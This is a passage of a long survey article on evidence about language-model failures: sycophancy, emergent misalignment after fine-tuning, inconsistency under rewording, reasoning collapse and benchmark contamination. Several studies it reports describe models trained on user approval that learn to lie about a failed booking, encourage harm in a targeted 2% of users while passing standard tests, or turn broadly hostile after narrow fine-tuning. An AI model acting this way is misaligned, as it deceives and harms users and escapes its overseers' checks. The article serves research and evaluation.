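The preference for agreement is modest, at 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of it is sensible, since raters in all three datasets tended to prefer the more agreeable reply when users made correct factual claims.

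Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak support to the idea that human feedback teaches flattery. This seems fair for Community Alignment but too generous to Chatbot Arena, where voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The figure was 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers also did not train a model on these labels, and the amplification formula shows that a small edge in the ratings can become a large one after training. The audit therefore weakens the general claim that raters like flattery, but it does not show that preference data is harmless.

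A separate experiment by the same team did involve training. Developers increasingly use LLM judges to reward a model's answers according to written criteria. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Llama 3.2 3B, trained for 1,000 steps on criteria that emphasised these values, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time. The rate was 36.9% with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value and 37.9% with neutral criteria.

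All 20 of the values chosen to produce an effect showed a gap in the same direction. The average gap was only 2.95 points, though it was still growing when training stopped. For 20 values picked at random, the direction varied. The experiment shows one way that sycophancy can enter training by accident, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The largest effect the team measured needed no training. They gave 14 released models a one-paragraph description of an invented user just before that user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average. Describing someone other than the user made little difference. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

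### Training on a thumbs-up

Engagement-seeking is harder to reproduce in a laboratory because a direct test would need users who can decide to stay longer or come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment here, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users, trained Llama 3 8B on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle.

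In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to give it. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

The researchers had set up the simulated users to approve of such replies, so it isn't very surprising that training produced them. But when only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while responding appropriately to everyone else. The exploitable users' descriptions at first included hints that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints. This model scored about the same on standard tests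 for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. A test that averages over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few users.

Adding safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, it replaced lying with subtler attempts to talk the user out of the booking, which are harder to detect.

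The results also held for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. This is only indirect evidence about engagement-seeking, because no real users took part, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the reward was approval rather than conversation length or return visits. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. The experiment shows that training on exploitable approval can produce manipulation. Training on time spent might plausibly produce chatbots that prolong conversations, but the experiment didn't test this.

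### Fine-tuning and guardrails

Fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose can also change its behavior in unintended ways. Earlier research had shown that it can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a different effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards, 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to programming were hostile, deceptive or dangerous. The original model gave no such answers. When they used the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

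Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same flawed code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The flawed code therefore can't fully explain the effect, and the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters.

The retrained models still refused most openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with such requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. A developer who checks only refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss a serious change. Such a check would also miss the change in the warm models described above, which made more errors but refused as often as before.

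Researchers who did follow-up work in 2026 agree that the broad misbehaviour can occur but not on how general it is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies across questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models misbehaved consistently across training runs, with the effect concentrated in the largest ones. This concentration in larger models fits the higher rate in GPT-4.1.

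The measured effect also depends on details of the training data and the scoring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a few well-behaved examples removed it almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery came from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that measured rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The controls make it hard to doubt that narrow training caused the change in GPT-4o, but the 20% rate is a much less stable finding, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from another model.

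### From the laboratory to a product

Experiments like these can show that something can cause a failure, but they are much worse at predicting how often it will happen, even in models already released. The user profiles are the clearest example. The same kind of profile barely affected one released model but raised inappropriate agreement by more than 20 points in another.

Gemma 4 31B has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model in the MATH experiment. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, which suggests that frontier models might need fewer. But fresh text weakened contamination more readily in the 93-million-parameter models than in the smallest ones, and frontier developers train on an enormous amount of text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies of MATH would make up about 0.0014%, compared with 2% for the largest model in the experiment.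 It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the threshold of 100 copies shouldn't be applied to commercial models.

Product developers also take steps that experimenters leave out. They can test a model before release and fix or discard a bad version, although the model that targeted 2% of its users would have passed the standard sycophancy tests. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated post-training, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. Their tests could therefore overstate the risk. The tests could also understate it, because the training conversations were less intimate than those on a companionship app.

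The results apply best to products made in much the same way as the experimental model. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on affectionate conversations is doing almost exactly what the warmth study did, and should expect the model to become less accurate unless its own tests show otherwise. Frontier assistants go through longer and mostly secret training, so the study is a reason to look for the problem in them but can't be used to estimate its size.

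## Tests that reword, repeat or lengthen a problem

To test a model for inconsistency, researchers take a question with a known answer, reword it without changing its meaning, give the model both versions and count how often the answer changes. Only the wording differs, so this is a controlled experiment on the input. It requires no retraining, so anyone with access to a commercial model can run it.

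Two things can make the count misleading. A rewording may accidentally change the meaning, so that a different answer is correct. The model's answer may also change by chance. A researcher can mostly prevent this by setting the temperature to 0, or measure it by repeating the original question.

### Thirteen models on reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran this test on 13 models, using samples of factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and the team discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a second, smaller model checked that the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs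 and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Rewording the questions mostly changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were less stable. A model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the rewordings on up to 23% of questions. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, 23.1% of the results changed while accuracy stayed exactly the same, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

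The paper's abstract describes these changes as answers alternating between correct and incorrect, which is accurate only for the maths. Answers to the factual questions could also be labelled "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B got 1.1% of SimpleQA right, but its label changed on 21.8% of the questions, so nearly all of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. The highest rate of switching between right and wrong is 23.3%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500. That is the smallest model in the study, and its percentages imply a sample of 129 problems, which gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 31%.

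Faghih and colleagues also define two measures of accuracy, one more lenient than the usual one and one stricter. Best-case accuracy counts a question as correct if the model gets at least one wording right, and all-correct accuracy counts it only if the model gets every wording right. A model that gets two of a question's three wordings right scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and averages two thirds across the wordings. For some models, best-case accuracy was about 30 points above accuracy on the original wording, which suggests that they contained the knowledge but didn't always retrieve it.

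GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, had these results:

| Benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Correct on every wording | Result changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

Much of the fall from 94% to 70% on GSM8K may come from flaws in the test. People disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked, and each problem had more than eight rewordings on average. If the faulty rewordings were spread evenly, about half of the problems would have at least one. A model passes a problem only if it answers every rewording correctly.

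A stricter check supports this suspicion. When the researchers kept only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, GPT-4.1's rate of changed results on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. GPT-3.5's rate stayed at about 13%. The researchers say their conclusions hold under the stricter filter, and for the weaker models they clearly do. But the filter removed a third to a half of the apparent instability on this benchmark for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and a little over a quarter for GPT-4o and Qwen-3 32B.

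Larger models and reasoning both helped. Letting Qwen-3 8B write out a long chain of reasoning raised its all-correct accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.5% to 94.2%. Reasoning helped less with recalling obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the largest Qwen model changed its result more often with reasoning (20.5%) than without it (15.0%).

By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, the models it tested were no longer the leading products. GPT-4.1 and the Qwen-3 family came out in spring 2025, and GPT-3.5 well before that, so the percentages shouldn't be quoted as rates for current chatbots.

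The team's proposed remedy is to have a model write several rewordings of a question before answering it. Six of the seven models tested this way on SimpleQA got more questions right, but the paper's headline figure doesn't show that wrong answers can rise much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it stopped declining to answer. Qwen-3 8B's correct answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28. Both models did much worse under a scoring rule that penalizes errors, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

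Some of the losses after rewording are probably due to ordinary sensitivity to wording, not contamination. On reworded GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1 failed 1.9% of those it had first got right and solved 22.4% of those it had first got wrong. Memorising the original wording can't explain the newly solved problems. Auditors often take a drop after rewording, for example on altered coding tasks, as a sign that a model memorised the original, so they may be counting some of this sensitivity as memorisation.

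### Newer models, and people

Newer models have done better, though on a much smaller test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten moral dilemmas, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten dilemmas, with or without extra reasoning.

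Ten pairs are too few to give a precise rate. The exact 95% interval for nine out of ten is about 56% to 99.7%. The wording may not have caused the one change in verdict, because Madur also asked every question three times without altering it. The verdict varied across those repeats on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full test, depending on the model and setting. A study that reports only changes between wordings will count this variation as sensitivity to wording.

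How consistent a model's answers should be depends on its use. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people as survey respondents. When questions about values were reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and eight other models 100%. Answers about a drug dose should always agree, but in a simulated survey the extra consistency is a defect, because the models are supposed to respond as people would.

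Some models are sensitive to the order of answer options, even when the wording stays the same. Reversing the options in a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing one option by about 4.4 points. In the same benchmark, the reversal changed three models' answers by half a point or less and a Mistral model's by 10.6 points.

### Right once and right every time

If a model answers a type of question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of answering five in a row correctly is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. For 23 in a row, the chance is below half. A small error rate therefore matters much more in a long automated task than in a single chat, where the user may notice the mistake and ask again.

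In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability in current models. Their benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single tries but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently.

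The calculation above doesn't apply to those two figures, because the exam groups its prompts into 136 families of four rather than asking each question five times. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts. Even two attempts at each variant would require eight correct answers, and a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass 78% of families. Four attempts at each would require sixteen correct answers, and the same model would pass 61%. The models did better than either rate, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families.

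A model that is always right on 86% of families and wrong about one time in five on the rest would reproduce this pattern. It would get about 97% of single tries right. Once the exam requires many attempts per family, it would pass about 86% of families, because it would almost never get through a difficult one without a mistake. This differs from random errors for users because they could safely hand over most easy tasks many times, while a few would fail repeatedly.

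The same five models scored 100% when they could retry and the best attempt counted, so they were able to do the tasks, but not consistently. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score of the five, at 92.4%. The weakest models had gaps of up to 80 points between their best-attempt and consistency scores.

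Three features of the exam limit what can be concluded from the 86%:

- It contains questions chosen because models fail them. Every family grew from a prompt that had tripped at least one of five models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at least once in four attempts. The failure rate on easy questions in general should be lower.
- The variants aren't pure rewordings. As Faisal explains, they may also change the objects or the layout, so a model can fail one because it is slightly harder.
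- Pictures dominate. 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

With 136 families, sampling error also makes one model's score of 86% uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. Kelly and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole families to account for the similarity of prompts within each family.

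Even with these limits, the exam is the best evidence that inconsistency persists in the models people now use. It is also hard to raise a model's score through memorisation, because Google keeps 432 of the prompts private.

### A judgement the model doesn't report

Models can also give inconsistent answers when asked for the same judgement in two different ways. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' searches, so the models had no way to find out that the questions had been answered. Each of six systems searched for related work and said in an ordinary answer whether the question had been studied. In a separate session, the same system received the papers it had found and had to answer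 yes or no.

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 39 of 40 questions (98%) to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 3 of its ordinary answers (8%). The gap between these two rates was at least 30 percentage points for all six systems. The typical ordinary answer acknowledged that the question was open, then claimed that earlier work had mostly answered it. GPT-6 Sol told one imaginary researcher, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open."

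Zyskind has evidence that the ordinary answers were inaccurate, not just more nuanced than a forced choice allows, though a careful expert might also say "no" to the blunt question and "partly" in conversation. On the questions from the accepted papers, the ordinary answers made 43 claims that some earlier paper came close to answering the question, and independent checks found 34 of them wrong. When the systems checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims themselves.

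In another experiment, the researcher replaced only the most closely related paper in a model's list with one on the same general topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for Astra, while the separate judgements hardly changed. Part of the cause therefore seems to be that a closely related paper shifts the written answer towards "already done", without changing what the model concludes when it has to choose.

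The failure occurs in only one direction. When someone had studied a question and the model had the paper, the six systems plainly reported this 88% to 100% of the time. More capable models also fail this way. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made more accurate judgments but had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.81 between capability and gap.

With shared paper lists, telling a model to state its judgement first raised plain reporting only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound old. Building the answer from a template raised Astra's plain reporting from 8% to 95%. The template used the model's own judgement and its own checks of the papers, so the improvement required no new knowledge.

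Two other language models assigned the labels, and the test used only 40 questions, all from one conference, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other fields. But the result matters for interpreting any benchmark of yes-or-no questions, because Astra would score 98% on such a test while giving researchers a misleading picture in most conversations.

### Kiwis, clauses and conflicting instructions

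*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

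The best-known result came from a variant that added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. Even for o1-preview, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, accuracy fell by 17.5 points. The Apple researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

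In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) re-examined the statistics and argued that, for many of the models, chance could explain the drop on the new versions. They also argued that much of the variation between versions was to be expected. For example, a model that gets each problem right with 90% probability has a standard deviation of 3 points on a set of 100 problems, so over 50 such sets, luck alone would spread its scores from roughly 83% to 97%. They also pointed out that the templates tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder.

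Their criticism doesn't apply to the tests with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far too large to be chance. The dispute there was about what the drops meant. *Researchers question AI's 'reasoning' ability* (TechCrunch, 2024) reported that an OpenAI researcher expected better prompts to fix such failures. Mehrdad Farajtabar of the Apple team replied that this might work for simple distractions but not for complex ones. A schoolchild might also reasonably assume that every number in a maths problem is there for a reason.

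In a later study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests of seven kinds, each with five levels. Six kinds don't change the correct answer: rewording, typing errors, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so. The study reports a "collapse point" for each kind, the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's starting accuracy. For example, a model that starts at 95% collapses when its accuracy falls below 76%.

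The four models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model phi4-mini, all old by the time the study appeared in August 2026. The stronger models mostly coped with changes of wording and format. Irrelevant sentences and padding still made GPT-4o mini's performance collapse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash handled both well. The irrelevant sentences may have been easier to ignore than Apple's misleading clauses, so this isn't an exact repeat of Apple's test, but it suggests that distraction was a weakness of particular models rather than of large language models in general.

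The performance of all four models fell sharply when they were given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a line presented as coming from an administrator. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, typically calculating an answer as if nothing were wrong. They were much better at noticing missing information or invented evidence.

The second weakness is plainly a failure, close to fabrication. The first is harder to judge. A prompt that contains a maths problem and an instruction to ignore part of it can be read in two ways, and a model that follows the instruction may still be able to do the maths. Golsefid treats sticking to the original problem as correct, which makes sense for a system that reads untrusted text but less sense for one that takes instructions from its user.

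### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another Apple team that included Mirzadeh and Farajtabar made a broader claim. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step while the rules stayed the same:

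- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

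On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain problem size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Two observations suggested that difficulty alone didn't explain this collapse. As the reasoning models approached it, they began to write less, although they had tokens left. They also failed at nearly the same size on the Tower of Hanoi when they were given the solution procedure and only had to carry it out.

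Alex Lawsen, with the model Claude Opus as co-author, replied within days with three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). First, a full list of moves for a large tower exceeds the models' output limit, and the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for this reason. Second, some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three can't get more than five pairs across, yet the test included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked every answer to them as a failure. Third, models wrote a correct program when asked for a short one that prints the moves for 15 discs.

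The second objection is right, but it doesn't account for all of the River Crossing failures, because the models were already failing on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The first objection is right only for the largest towers. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and at roughly ten tokens a move the list takes about 10,000 tokens, well under the 64,000 limit. The list would start to exceed the limit at around 13 discs, which need 8,191 moves, but accuracy had collapsed by ten discs. The reply's estimate of the tokens needed grew with the square of the number of moves, which is far too many for a plain list. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

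In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removes the problem of output length, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The original River Crossing result therefore depended heavily on the choice of puzzles, and output limits don't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi result.

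### Slips and missing methods

A collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. A tower of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a single illegal move spoils the solution. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect run is p raised to the number of moves:

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
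| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of solving it without a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, that chance is 77% with eight discs, 60% with nine, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 1.7% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy per move is the same throughout. In the Apple experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake on ten discs after about 100 correct moves. That implies about 99% accuracy per move, which makes a perfect run of 1,023 moves practically impossible.

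Occasional slips don't explain why the models the Apple team tested put in less effort near the collapse, since a model that slipped now and then would keep writing moves. The models may have stopped early because the task looked too long, as some of their replies suggested. Either account fits the models' failure to benefit from being given the solution procedure, since neither problem comes from lacking a procedure. Early failure on a solvable 11-move River Crossing puzzle is better evidence that a model lacked a working method. Occasional slips can't be the reason there, because a model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete the puzzle 90% of the time.

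Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models both the plan and the facts needed for a long but trivial task, keeping a running total, so that only execution could fail. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were reading. Errors in such models therefore aren't independent, and the table is too optimistic for them. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before each answer, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

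In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The solution took 1,048,575 moves and contained no errors. Each call to the model produced a single move, following a strategy given in the prompt. They repeated the call for each move, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer had a clear lead.

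Voting works here because it makes a wrong move much less likely. If each vote is right with probability p and the first answer to lead by k votes wins, the wrong answer wins with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. With 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, that is about one in a billion per move, or roughly 0.1% over the million moves. But voting only removes errors that vary between attempts. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, voting will select the wrong answer. The demonstration also supplied the strategy, so it shows that the model can execute a method reliably but doesn't test whether it could have found the method.

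### What the proofs of 2026 settle

The Apple papers left open whether these systems could sustain a long chain of original reasoning. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, answered that question in November 2026 by releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It could not have been recalled from the training data, because the data contained no solution.

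The proof refutes the general claim that language models can only imitate reasoning they have seen. It doesn't refute the specific results about Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini, which may well have been accurate for those models. It also doesn't measure how often a current model makes mistakes. Lean rejects invalid steps and the system can retry until it finds valid ones, so the model's mistakes don't appear in the finished proof. The Tower of Hanoi test allowed no such corrections. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

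Most requests to a chatbot come without a reliable way to check the answer. Kelly and colleagues cite the proof and show that models of the same period miscount coffee mugs. These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The proof shows the most a system can do with many attempts and a reliable way to reject the bad ones, while the exam measures how often a model is right when every answer counts. A company that wants to automate a task can use repeated attempts if it has some way to test the output, as with code that must pass a set of tests. It usually has no such test for a summary of a contract or a description of a photograph, so the consistency score is the better guide for those tasks.

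## Audits of released models and of the benchmarks themselves

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. To check for contamination, they have to examine the model's outputs and consider what else could have produced them. Finding a test question on the web, or getting a model to guess a missing word in it, is weak evidence because there are many innocent explanations. A lower score on a newly written version of the test than on the original is stronger evidence. Slightly altering the original tasks is usually better still, because the two versions then differ in fewer ways. The most convincing evidence is a model writing out test material that wasn't in its prompt.

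### Questions on the web and missing words

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They drew 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question as contaminated if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. This shows that a developer could have collected those questions, but not that any model learned them. The paper also calculates a resulting gain in accuracy of 4 points by multiplying the average accuracy (74%) by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the gain directly.

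The researchers also hid one word of each question, and separately one of its wrong answers, and asked the models to fill the gap. On average, 72.5% of the questions were flagged on at least one of these tasks. Reddy M and Karmakar call this strong evidence of memorisation because random guessing would almost never succeed. But models don't guess at random, and anyone who remembers school biology can complete "Mitochondria supply most of a cell's ____" without having seen the exam. The rule for flagging a question lacks the relevant comparison, which is with new questions that the models can't have seen.

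DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a technical fault than memorisation. It never restored a hidden word, while the other five models did so 50% to 62% of the time. It also got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, against 53% to 83% for the others. The paper interprets these results as an unusual form of memorisation, but a scoring program that misread the model's replies would produce similar scores.

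### New copies and altered tasks

In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues presented GSM1k, the best-known replica of a benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time lost little.

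A gap like this can have several causes. The new problems may be slightly harder despite the matching. The gap may also be due to chance, since with 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy around 80%, a model's scores on two equally hard sets can differ by 3 points. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of problems resembling the test without including the test itself, which makes the score misleading, as contamination does. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and the GAIR lab, calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for contamination, where the test examples themselves enter the training data.

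Gavin Lo and Justin Lo used altered tasks instead in MaxxBench, published in October 2026. They took 89 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. When the Benchleaking researchers ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

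The researchers suggest that the models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. That is plausible, but an unusual naming rule also gives the models one more thing to get wrong, and harder tasks would lower both scores in much the same way. Applying the same kinds of alteration to tasks written after the models' training could separate these explanations. The models can't have memorised those originals, so any drop in scores would show how much harder the alterations make a task.

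### Writing out the rest of the test

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids most of these problems. It uses base models and works as follows:

1. Give the model a few solved examples from a benchmark (usually five), followed by one test question.
2. Let it answer, but switch off the rules that would normally stop it there. A base model then tends to produce more questions and answers in the same format.
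3. Compare each of these with the rest of the test set, leaving out the question and the examples that were in the prompt.
4. Count a match only if the model has reproduced the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together.

The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but accepts no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model has to reproduce the entire description and the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count.

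The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of the test questions that leaked on six of them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
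| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions. It reproduced a typo in problem 67, "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base also produced problem 67 with that typo. In one OpenBookQA run, ERNIE generated the next 15 questions of the test, and 14 matched completely.

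This is hard to explain unless the model was exposed to the test. Programming skill alone would not lead a model to the typo or the order of the questions. WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, and the researchers don't treat these matches as evidence.

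The results establish that two of the four models were trained on a large part of at least one test, but not who put it in the training data or why. A developer might have added benchmark files deliberately or failed to filter them out of a web crawl. The data also don't support the title's claim that contamination is accelerating, since a comparison of four base models at one time can't show a trend.

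### Marking the leaked answers wrong

The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview 1.3.

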